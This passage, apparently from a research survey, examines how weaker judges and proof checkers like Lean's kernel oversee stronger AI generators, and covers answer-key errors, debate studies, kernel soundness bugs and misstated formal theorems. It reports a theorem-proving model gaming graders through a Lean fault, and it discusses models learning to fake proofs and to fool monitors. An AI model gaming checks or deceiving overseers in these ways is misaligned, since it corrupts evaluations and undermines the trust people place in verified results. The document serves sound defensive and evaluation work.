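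No human marked the answers, so the study shows only that the judges agreed with each other and got the obvious cases right, not that their marks were correct. All six sets of essays scored within 0.04 of one another under every condition, either because they were equally good or because the judges couldn't tell them apart. The judges were also hardly weaker than the writers, since they were the same models. The most cautious reading is that a judge with an answer key gains nothing from being more capable than the writer. How much less capable the judge can be is an open question, as Lin says.

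Lin also found no sign that judges favour their own family of models, and neither did *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), an earlier study of free-form questions with reference answers. That conflicts with *Graders should cheat*, but the tasks differ, and awarding points against an official answer leaves much less room for taste than choosing the nicer of two answers.

### When only the debaters have the information

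Some of the best-known experiments on weak judges withheld information from the judge instead of providing extra help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued for opposing answers to a question about it. The judge saw their arguments but not the story, and a tool marked which quotations in the arguments appeared in the story.

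| What the judge had, besides the question and two answers | Model judges | Human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser, assigned the right answer half the time | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% |

(The last human figure comes from the people who answered the questions when the dataset was built.) For human judges, the debate was about as good as reading the story. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judge's accuracy, but making a lone adviser more persuasive lowered it. Zhang and colleagues point out that in an earlier study with human judges, many of the errors judges made with a single adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

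Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made the comparison across nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When only the debaters had the article, debate beat a judge who answered without the article, but not one who could read it. They call a judge who sees only quotations "artificially" limited. A model judge who lacks the article may be just as able as the debaters, so these experiments show how much information a debate can convey to a judge, but provide little evidence about whether a less able judge could follow a hard argument.

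They do suggest giving the judge the source whenever there is one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gave three judge models 1,100 claims to check, with and without the document behind each claim. Like *Variation in Verification*, it measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing gets 0.5. The worst judge with the document scored 0.775, and the best judge without it scored 0.587. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

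When the researchers swapped in the source document for a different question, the judge's false alarms on error-free answers rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per answer. This is a risk for anyone who relies on saved search results.

Debate can also help when nobody hides anything, if the judge knows less. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about little-known scientific developments, before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A single adviser brought no gain. Model judges started at around 85% in one version of the experiment. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet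 4's to 79.0%, though the second change could be chance. One explanation is that the debaters could supply facts that the people lacked but the models mostly already had.

### Who wrote the key

A judge with an answer key benefits from the ability of whoever wrote it. Human examiners wrote the answers in Lin's study, and human experts wrote the Olympiad solutions. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote the references, and the judges were 11 weaker open models that had to pick the response people preferred.

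The judges were right 72.3% of the time with a standard prompt, 73.3% when each first wrote its own reference answer, and 74.0% when given GPT-4o's reference. Adding detailed instructions on how to use GPT-4o's reference raised accuracy to 79.1%. With a better prompt but no reference, accuracy was 73.7%, so most of the improvement came from combining the reference with the instructions.

A key the judge writes itself barely helps, because it contains only what the judge already knew. This makes the method hard to use for overseeing the strongest model available, since no stronger model exists to write the key. If the generator writes it, the key will share the generator's mistakes, and the judge will accept them. A developer can still save money by having a trusted strong model write keys for many cheap judges, but it then has to trust those keys.

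### Errors in the key

Keys written by experts contain mistakes too. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems and other experts reviewed them. A script compares each submitted answer with the known one. Epoch AI had earlier re-examined a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026 it reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, after human review. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 of the original 350 and removing 12.

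Epoch does not say how many of these errors were in the answers and how many were in the wording of the questions. Either kind leads a judge who has only the key to reject good work. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The errors therefore did little harm to comparisons between models, but they made the old key unreliable for deciding whether a particular answer was right.

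As with faulty tests, errors in an answer key cause more trouble as the generator gets stronger. Suppose a key is wrong on 5% of problems and no wrong answer ever matches it. If the generator is right half the time, about 5% of the answers marked wrong are correct. If it is right 95% of the time, about half are.

The answer key also has to be kept from the generator. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI, which commissioned the 300 core problems, has access to all the problems and solutions except a holdout set. Anyone using FrontierMath to grade an OpenAI model therefore has to use the holdout set or trust that OpenAI hasn't trained on the rest.

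### Correct answers that differ from the key

Even a perfect key can mislead a judge if the task has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues had a model look for errors in news summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 0.565 with no source, 0.769 with the article, 0.552 with a correct human-written summary instead of the article, and 0.618 with both. Adding the summary to the article lowered accuracy because the judge then flagged 70% of correct sentences as errors, up from 31% with the article alone. A true sentence can look unsupported if the reference summary omits what it describes, and the judge seems to have relied on the summary even when it also had the article.

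The reference did help on questions with one right answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the background text and 0.645 with neither. Kumar and colleagues work at a company, Hosho. Their summary result comes from one dataset and one judge model, though it was the same in three runs. That result fits the first section's figures for answer-matching programs, which rejected more correct answers in general science than in mathematics, where correct answers are easier to match.

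Some items have no single right answer, even in principle. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) examines the usual practice of reducing several people's ratings to one "gold" rating per item and picking the judge model that agrees with it most often. When items are ambiguous or raters have good reasons to disagree, this practice can pick a judge that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods.

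A judge may also ignore the answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judge models to grade against the reference they were given. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in grading against the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because it marked down answers that matched the new reference but contradicted its own beliefs. Qwen3-30B did about as badly, but lost only 14 percentage points with its reasoning mode on. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points.

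Some of the replacement answers were absurd, such as a person who has never played football as the answer to a question about goalkeepers, and the losses were smaller with plausible wrong answers. Although distrusting a false key is arguably sensible, a judge can't tell a false key from a surprising true one, and a key is most useful when it contradicts what the judge believes. Making the judge bigger did not help. For short answers, a program that compares strings may be safer because it has no beliefs of its own to use instead of the key.

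### When nobody has the answer

Unsolved problems have no answer key. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath: Open Problems* (2026) describes a benchmark that instead uses a program to check answers, and a mathematician confirms any that pass. For another 68 open problems, from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch AI uses formal statements and a proof checker. Both approaches need a precise specification, which many open questions lack.

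Some questions get an answer key only later. If a model forecasts next month's inflation, the judge can record the forecast, wait for the actual figure, and score it without knowing any economics. The key can't leak beforehand because it doesn't exist yet. One forecast proves little, since a forecast made with 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten, so the judge needs many of them. For a plan that takes ten years to play out, the outcome comes too late to be useful.

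Checking against held-out data is faster. A hospital that wants a model to predict which patients will return within a month can keep back 1,000 past records and compare the model's predictions with the known outcomes. The judge doesn't have to understand the method, and a method that merely memorised the other records will do badly. But if the hospital recorded its patients in a misleading way, the held-out records are misleading too, and the judge can't tell this from a good score. The score also stops meaning much if the generator gets many tries against the same 1,000 records, because it can keep whatever happens to fit them.

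A judge can also make a partial answer key by planting errors, as in mutation testing, and checking whether a reviewing model finds them. The key covers only the planted errors, and the judge has to be able to invent mistakes like the ones it needs to catch.

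## The record of small proof checkers facing AI-written proofs

A proof checker needs no answer key, so Epoch AI can use one to grade attempts at Erdős's unsolved problems. Lean's kernel, a small proof checker, can't plan a proof or tell a deep theorem from a trivial one, yet people use it to accept or reject proofs by the strongest models available. If a weak judge can reliably check a stronger generator anywhere, it should be able to do so with formal proofs.

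Many of these proofs are too long to read. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* puts Anthropic's formalisation of the theorem at 13 million lines of Lean. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) report in *AXLE* that their company's proof-checking service has handled more than 500 million requests.

The record of such checkers contains only the faults that people found and reported, so it can't show how many remain.

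### From source text to a verdict

Very little of what a person or model writes reaches the kernel. For example, a theorem with three lines of source text states that if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true.

```
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Lean processes it in four steps.

1. The parser turns the text into a structured form, as a compiler does with a program.
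2. The elaborator works out what that form means and fills in whatever the author left out. It also runs the tactics, which are small programs that build proofs. Here `intro h` assumes "p and q" and names the assumption `h`, and `exact` builds a proof of "q and p" from the two halves of `h`.
3. The elaborator hands over a proof term, a complete expression with no tactics left in it: `fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) => And.intro h.right h.left`. This is a function. Given two statements and a proof of "p and q", it returns a proof of "q and p".
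4. The kernel computes the type of the proof term and compares it with the theorem's statement.

The last step works because every expression in Lean has a type, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. In the example, `h.right` has type q and `h.left` has type p. `And.intro` takes proofs of two statements and returns a proof that both hold. The whole term therefore has the type "if p and q, then q and p", as the theorem requires. If the tactics had put the two halves in their original order, the term would have proved "p and q" again, and the kernel would have rejected it.

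A proof term for a research result can have millions of parts, but the kernel applies the same fixed rules to each. Tactics can contain bugs, and a language model can write the source text without understanding it. Neither problem can make a correct kernel accept a bad proof, because a bad proof produces a term of the wrong type.

### What has to work for the verdict to be right

This design meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built an early proof-checking language in the 1960s. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it turns every proof into an object that a small, separate program can check. The user then has to trust only that program, however clever or unreliable the software that found the proof.

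Isabelle and HOL Light, two other proof assistants, get a similar guarantee from a different design, the LCF architecture. The programming language allows only the kernel to create a value of the type "theorem", so they don't need to store a proof object. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, points out that both designs ignore the proof that a person would read. He wants readable proofs partly because sceptical mathematicians may want an assurance that doesn't rest on a computer.

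In practice, the trusted base is larger than the kernel.

| Part of the trusted base | What can go wrong | Usual safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel | It accepts a term that breaks the rules | A second kernel |
| Axioms | The proof assumes something false, or assumes its own conclusion | An axiom report |
| Definitions and statement | The theorem differs from the claim people think it settles | A person who reads them |
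| Build process | Programs that run during the build change what the kernel receives or what the user sees | A sandbox, and a fresh check of the exported proof |
| Runtime, libraries and hardware | The kernel's code is right but the machine computes something else | A kernel built on different software, or another machine |

The build process belongs on the list because a Lean file is a program. It can define its own notation and run code while Lean reads it, including code that writes to the disk. Mathematicians use these features for convenient symbols and new tactics. A hostile file could use them to change the meaning of the word "theorem" in the lines that follow.

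Faults also turn up below the kernel. In kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers*, a Claude agent spent a weekend attacking a compression library with a Lean proof of correctness. After 105 million test runs, it had found no memory faults in the verified code, but it had found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. That fault affected every version of Lean up to then. The agent also found a way to crash the library's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

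Paulson's 2022 post considers a dishonest user, a contractor who is paid for a verified operating system but cuts corners and hides it, perhaps by tampering with how formulas appear on the screen. Guarding against this would require building proof assistants with the methods of security engineering, which Paulson thought "smacks of paranoia". A model that earns its training reward whenever a checker accepts its proof has the same incentive as that contractor.

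### Axiom reports

In Lean, an author who hasn't yet proved a step can write `sorry` in its place. Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which assumes whatever the step needed, and the file still compiles, with a warning.

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For the example above, the list is empty. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms: equivalent statements are equal, related elements become equal when a relation merges them, and one can choose an element from any non-empty type. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

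DeepSeek reported that the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, its 2025 theorem-proving model, had used a fault in Lean 4.9.0, according to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026). A tactic that searches for proofs sometimes left a gap without any warning. Grading scripts looked for compiler errors and the word "sorry", found neither, and counted the proofs as complete. The kernel worked correctly, but the terms it received contained `sorryAx`. Nobody checked Lean's report of the axioms each proof depends on, which would have shown this.

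Vamshi and Yang ran the axiom report on every compiled proof by three models on four benchmarks. They used Lean 4.15.0, a later version that still had the fault. The results below are for the DeepSeek model on PutnamBench, a set of 659 formal problems from a university mathematics competition.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems with a proof that compiled | Problems solved after the audit |
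| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With four times as many independent attempts, the model gained one real solution and four false ones. Retrying had the same effect with faulty test suites. In the largest run, 19 of the 44 apparent solutions were false. The other two models produced no false solutions on any benchmark.

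The axiom report also exposed a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem by Trail of Bits, a security company. While trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6, its staff found that the compiled version of one text-handling function could return a different answer from the function's definition in Lean. That disagreement amounts to a contradiction, from which anything follows in ordinary logic, so Lean accepted a proof of the theorem a few lines long. But the proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and takes the answer as an axiom, so the axiom report listed an extra axiom. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the bug report, and one for the disagreement five days after the bug report.

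### Second kernels and Comparator

Axiom reports don't help if the kernel itself is wrong, but a user can export the proof term and check it with a different kernel. The main alternative is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another is Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, which is written in Lean. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel's C++ code, so it probably shares some of that kernel's bugs.

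Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, puts several safeguards together for proofs from people or models that the user doesn't trust.

1. The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, without a proof.
2. Comparator builds the submitted solution in a sandbox, so that any code in it can't reach the rest of the system.
3. It exports the solution's definitions and proof terms to a file that holds only data, with nothing to run.
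4. Outside the sandbox, it compares the exported theorem with the trusted statement, checks the axioms, and runs the kernel on the exported terms from the beginning. It can run nanoda on them as well.

Xin and colleagues compared Comparator with their own strict checker on 1,000 requests from AXLE's ordinary traffic. Their checker rejects gaps, unusual axioms and altered statements, but it doesn't re-run the kernel on everything in the file. Its median time was 0.97 seconds, compared with 95.7 seconds for Comparator, which exceeded the ten-minute limit on 62 requests. The two agreed on all of the other 938, accepting 58 and rejecting 880.

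If Comparator's verdicts are right, the fast checker's false acceptance rate on this traffic is probably below about 0.34%. That is far better than any model judge's rate in the experiments, but these generators weren't trying to fool the checker. Xin and colleagues state that people can craft files that pass their checker and fail Comparator, and they recommend the slower tools for untrusted code. They also list model training as one of the service's main uses, and training is where a generator is most likely to come across such files.

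Proof checkers helped more than 50 contributors, many of them strangers to one another, work together on the Equational Theories Project. They set out to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others, a total of 22,028,942 questions. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that every contribution was checked by Lean, by a tool that replays the proofs through Lean's kernel, and by lean4lean. To guard against proofs that exploit a fault in the software, which an AI tool might submit, the project allowed only a few trusted axioms and banned `native_decide`.

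Even there, the full result depended on more software than it seemed to. Lean checked about 600,000 of the answers, and programs outside Lean derived the remaining millions from those using simple rules, such as that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

### The soundness bugs of 2026

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Nearly every major proof assistant has had one, including HOL Light, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). People usually demonstrate such a bug by proving the statement `False`, which should have no proof and from which every other statement follows.

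In 2026 AI models became good at finding these bugs. In March, researchers using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven in Rocq's kernel. On 22 July, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a bug in Lean's kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use this bug, and such a program could already fake a result in more direct ways. The bug did not affect Comparator, which keeps such programs out of the kernel's process.

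Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians believe this, but nobody has proved it. Kumar produced his disproof with AI assistance. It had no gaps, and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

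Kumar knew the disproof was false. He had found a kernel bug and used it to draw attention to his company, which relies on a rival checker. Reviewers who read the proof could see that it was not legitimate. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The Lean team pushed a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes at length from the team's postmortem, which explains why two checkers failed at once. Lean's kernel skipped a type check in one kind of data type definition. nanoda made that check but missed a different one elsewhere, and a single proof exploited both faults. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. lean4lean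 had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for these definitions is a port of the kernel's.

Kumar thinks both bugs surfaced at about the same time by coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had become available. If the model did use the report, a published bug is a risk to everyone who hasn't updated. Lean (2026) now advises people who check possibly malicious proofs to keep nanoda up to date as well.

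Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, includes fixes for three more bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three with the company's internal models and reported them. According to Lean (2026), each is triggered only by a deliberately constructed input. The bugs matter to someone checking proofs from an untrusted source, but not to a mathematician compiling their own work.

| Fixed in | What failed | Checkers without the fault |
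| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.32.1, July | The kernel missed a malformed value | Comparator |
| 4.32.2, July | The kernel skipped a type check in some data type definitions | Current nanoda |
| 4.34.0, September | The kernel's answer to a question could depend on which questions came before | nanoda and lean-inductive-models, a newer checker |
| 4.34.0, September | The kernel let a malformed term through as an ordinary one | lean4lean, as far as the Lean team knows |
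| 4.34.0, September | A counter in the runtime's memory management could overflow | Kernels not built on Lean's runtime, such as nanoda |

No single alternative checker would have been enough, because lean4lean shared the Collatz bug and nanoda shared the second September bug. But for each of the four bugs that could get past Comparator's standard check, the current version of at least one other checker would probably have rejected the proof.

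Checking a proof with two kernels written by different people gives less protection than it seems to, because the generator chooses the input and can combine a fault in one kernel with a different fault in the other, as the Collatz proof demonstrated. The protection depends on how many separate faults a generator has to find and whether it can fit them into one proof. Unlike two model judges, the two kernels are unlikely to share a fault, so an invalid proof would very rarely pass both if the inputs were random.

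### The bet

In September 2026, two formal-methods practitioners bet $256, for charity, on whether someone will publish, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but is wrong. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have discussed the proof, and the flaw must have taken at least 48 hours to find. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a formal statement that subtly differs from the claimed result.

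Both bettors expect more soundness bugs, and both expect AI models to use them. They disagree about whether experts will notice quickly.

The pessimist, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years and also in computer security, expects AI companies to train heavily on proof checking because it gives a clear reward for every attempt. Models trained this way regularly learn to cheat, and he sees no reason why Lean would be an exception. His security work has taught him that nobody can guarantee a system against attacks they haven't thought of, including ones that exploit the physics of memory chips. Both bettors also worry that a model that has learned to defeat the kernel and its human or AI monitors could probably deceive people in other settings.

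The optimist writes and reviews Lean's extension programs and knows many ways to trick Lean. He expects the defenders to win for two main reasons. First, any proof that exploits a kernel bug must end up in Comparator's data file, which can't run code, so experts can examine it safely. Second, a fake that passes one check usually looks wrong under another. For example, when someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz proof back out as ordinary source text, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Hiding a trick also takes unusual commands, which a text search can often find.

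The Collatz episode supports the optimist up to a point. Reviewers saw through the proof, and the fix took an hour once Gopinathan reported the bug. But a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts suspicion, Kumar wanted people to notice, and the proof was short enough to read. None of this would apply to a false step deep inside millions of lines supporting a theorem that everyone already believes. The optimist himself says he worries about a small trick in a very large proof.

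The DeepSeek case supports the pessimist. Nobody asked the model to find faults in Lean, but it came to use one on a benchmark, and false solutions increased with the number of attempts. The fault lay outside the kernel and one command exposed it, so this was a far easier target than Comparator. The pessimist also wonders whether OpenAI's models found some of Lean's bugs while gaming a reward. The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 attribute the September bugs to adversarial testing, which suggests that people were looking for them on purpose.

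The result of the bet will be hard to interpret, because the pessimist can win through either a bug or a misleading statement. If the pessimist wins because a definition was subtly wrong, we will learn little about kernels.

### Who checks the checker

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that no amount of checking ends the need for trust. In 1979, they and the computer scientist Alan Perlis claimed that a proof becomes convincing when mathematicians read, criticise and reuse it. Their new paper responds to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, 162 of which came with Lean proofs. They write that believing those proofs requires trusting the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system underneath, and the model's reasoning.

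The last item doesn't belong on the list because, if the kernel is correct, how the model arrived at its proof doesn't matter. DeMillo and Lipton also blame the Collatz failure on "shared architectural blind spots" in Lean and nanoda, but the postmortem describes two unrelated bugs.

If a false lemma got into a shared library, every theorem built on it would be in doubt, and a model could use it to prove any statement. But after a fix, anyone can run the corrected kernel on every stored proof, and those that depended on the bug will fail. Human refereeing has no equivalent remedy. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, the official kernel needs about 34 minutes of computing time to recheck Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Mathlib contains more than 250,000 theorems, and it passes on the version released after the September fixes.

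The faults that people found were small and repairable, and Mathlib, at least, did not depend on them. When a model judge catches 17% of a stronger model's wrong solutions, there is no comparable fault that someone could fix in an hour. But this record comes from a period when most of the people who found bugs reported them, and training gives a generator no incentive to report a bug it finds.

### Repairs

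The main response has been to write more checkers. In February 2026, Breitner (2026) counted five on the Lean Kernel Arena, only three of them complete. By late November the site listed 36, including variants of the same program, in languages from Rust to COBOL. Fifteen, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test suite, but lean4lean also rejected seven of the 150 valid proofs.

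These scores measure how well a checker handles faults that people have already found or imagined, so a perfect score is little evidence that it will handle unknown ones. Adding checkers helps only to the extent that they are independent, and developers who port or study the same kernel can copy its mistakes.

A more ambitious approach is to prove that the kernel is correct. Candle, which Kumar co-wrote, is a checker for the logic of HOL Light with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. lean4lean aims to do the same for Lean, but its proof is still incomplete for some kinds of data type, including the kind involved in the Collatz bug. Proving a kernel correct also requires a precise statement of its rules. According to the optimist in the bet, Lean doesn't fully have one, because its rules are partly whatever the official kernel accepts. A verified kernel would not end the regress,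 since another kernel has to check its correctness proof, and for lean4lean that is Lean's own kernel. But a model's proof would then have to get past a program whose correctness people had established in advance, which would leave much less to exploit than software that has only passed its tests.

The Lean team has also made the official kernel stricter. As of version 4.34.0, it type-checks some of the rules it generates, limits the size of the numbers it computes, and no longer builds with older versions of GMP, an arithmetic library whose bugs could lead to wrong results in rare cases.

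For people who evaluate AI systems, the easiest improvement is a stricter checking procedure. The axiom report would have removed every false DeepSeek solution that Vamshi and Yang found, and Comparator with an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the Collatz proof. Training is harder to protect. Comparator takes about 100 times the computing resources per proof, so few developers will run it on every attempt when a model makes thousands per training step. If they use a fast checker for the reward and the strict one only for published results, the model may learn to produce fake proofs before the strict checker catches them.

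## Whether a machine-checked theorem says what was claimed

Even a sound kernel can't settle whether a formal statement is the one people have in mind. The twin prime conjecture, for example, holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ,
    n < p ∧ n < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧
    p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (q - p) ^ 2 ≤ 4
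```

In words, for every number *n* there are two different primes above *n* whose squared difference is at most 4. The author squared the difference so that it wouldn't matter which prime is larger. But *p* and *q* are natural numbers, which can't be negative, and Lean defines 2 − 3 in the natural numbers as 0. So for any two primes above *n*, if *p* is the larger, *q* − *p* is 0 and the last condition holds. The formal statement is therefore equivalent to there being infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved, rather than to the twin prime conjecture.

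Every kernel would accept that proof, and the axiom report would list nothing unusual. Comparator would also accept it if the user had put this version of the statement in the trusted file. Replacing the last condition with *q* = *p* + 2 fixes the statement.

### What a reader has to inspect

The reader can skip the proof, because a strange lemma or a badly chosen definition that appears only there can't make the conclusion false. The reader does need to read the final statement, every definition it uses, and every definition those use, down to ones they already trust. In the example, the fault is in the minus sign.

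Famous problems can rest on many definitions. In January 2026, *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026) started a discussion among Lean users that soon turned to a public collection of formal statements of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. One of them is, roughly, to determine whether a smooth fluid flow described by the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth or can break down at some moment.

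The formal version described a solution partly by its end time and the region where the equations have to hold. Mirek Olšák, one of the Lean users, ruled out both possible answers in a few lines. A solution that never breaks down must have an infinite end time, but the file declared the end time as a real number, so no such solution could exist. Under the file's definition, a solution broke down if it could not be extended to a later time. Olšák took an arbitrary solution, replaced its region with the empty set and added 1 to its end time. The equations hold in an empty region because it has no points where they could fail, so every solution can be extended and none breaks down.

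Another user worried that an AI might find such a trick and bury it in a long, serious-looking proof. The fault would still be in the statement's definitions, where a reader could find it however long the proof was.

Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* describes what appears to be the same collection, and its maintainers closed the empty-region loophole in April. They also removed a version of the Navier–Stokes problem that asked only for a proof that one of the official alternatives holds, which follows without any fluid dynamics. Someone reintroduced that version in July, and the maintainers removed it again in September. An independent review that month found that every problem counted as in NP, and that the Hodge conjecture statement was true because the geometric objects it described had no points. A two-dimensional toy model could satisfy the statement about Yang–Mills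 theory, a framework from particle physics. The maintainers no longer accept proofs of the Hodge and Yang–Mills statements. A faithful Hodge statement would need several pieces of mathematics that Mathlib doesn't contain.

### Mis-stated theorems in benchmarks

Developers often test theorem-proving models on sets of formal problems, which people rarely read as closely as they read a Millennium problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five of these sets in their various versions, about 10,000 problems in all. They wrote programs that look for risky patterns, such as a division whose denominator might be zero, and issue a warning if they try and fail to prove that the risk can't arise.

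The programs issued 4,833 warnings, and 398 of them come with a machine-checked demonstration of a fault. Neither figure is an error rate, because several of the problem sets are copies of one another, one statement can trigger several warnings, and half of the 398 concern a single benchmark that assumed axioms. In FormalMath, the largest set, the programs demonstrated 141 faults among 5,560 problems, 55 of them by finding numbers for which the theorem is false. The programs can't detect a statement that is true and provable but differs from the problem it was meant to express.

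| What went wrong | Example | Effect on the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean gives a value to an undefined operation | 2 ÷ 0 is 0, and so is the square root of −1 | The meaning changes without any error message |
| The assumptions contradict each other | A number had to be the smallest period, but 0 always counted as a period | Any conclusion follows |
| Part of the question is missing | The original also asks when an inequality becomes an equality | Easier than intended |
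| A variable has no definition | A formula uses *u* without the condition *u* = *y* − 2*x* | False, so nobody can prove it |

The last example had a second fault. The original problem had two variables swapped in its formula, so even a perfect translation would have been false.

Faults in formal statements can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with demonstrated faults and gave both versions to two theorem-proving models. Neither model solved any of the faulty versions, but after the corrections one solved three problems and the other solved two. On ProofNet, where the faulty statements were often too weak, repairing them lowered the scores.

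A judge who can't read Lean might ask another model whether a statement matches the original. Researchers tested this on 92 problems with known faults, asking about six types of error for each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real, so a person would have to sort through about three false alarms for every real error. Both models tested did badly on translation errors, where the Lean text looks plausible but doesn't capture the intended problem. These figures measure how well models find mistranslations. They can't be used to estimate how often models make them, because the 92 problems came from places where people had already reported faults.

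Auditors make mistakes too. The paper's example of a missing assumption is a textbook exercise about a linear map on a finite-dimensional space. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional", which the researchers call essential. But the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, so the Lean version is a valid generalization of the exercise.

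A surprisingly short proof of a hard problem is a good reason to reread the statement, though a misstated theorem can also have a long proof. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle resolved Problem 124 on the Erdős list by proving a weaker statement than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the mistake until the trivial proof appeared.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. According to Mint, an unreleased model took about 88 hours to find it, and formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and Lean code.

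In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written proof with the Lean code in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. To show that two solutions to the constructed problem must have the same velocity, the written proof bounds an integral involving pressure. Its bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The bound in the Lean code also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and the written proof's bound can't be recovered from it. The Lean argument uses different inequalities and avoids a published theorem that the written proof cites. The researchers also found a mismatch in another lemma, where the number of derivatives differs.

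They trace such mismatches to how AI systems produce formal proofs.

1. A person or model writes the theorem in Lean.
2. The AI drafts a Lean proof, using the written proof as a guide.
3. Lean checks the draft. If it fails, the AI revises it and tries again.
4. The process stops when Lean accepts a proof of the theorem.

No step in this loop compares the accepted proof with the written one. If the written argument has a gap, the AI can fill it or prove the theorem another way, and Lean accepts the proof in either case. The Lean proof then shows that the theorem is true, but not that the paper's argument works.

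Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is as secure as the formal statement, but the kernel checked a different proof from the one mathematicians have been trying to read.

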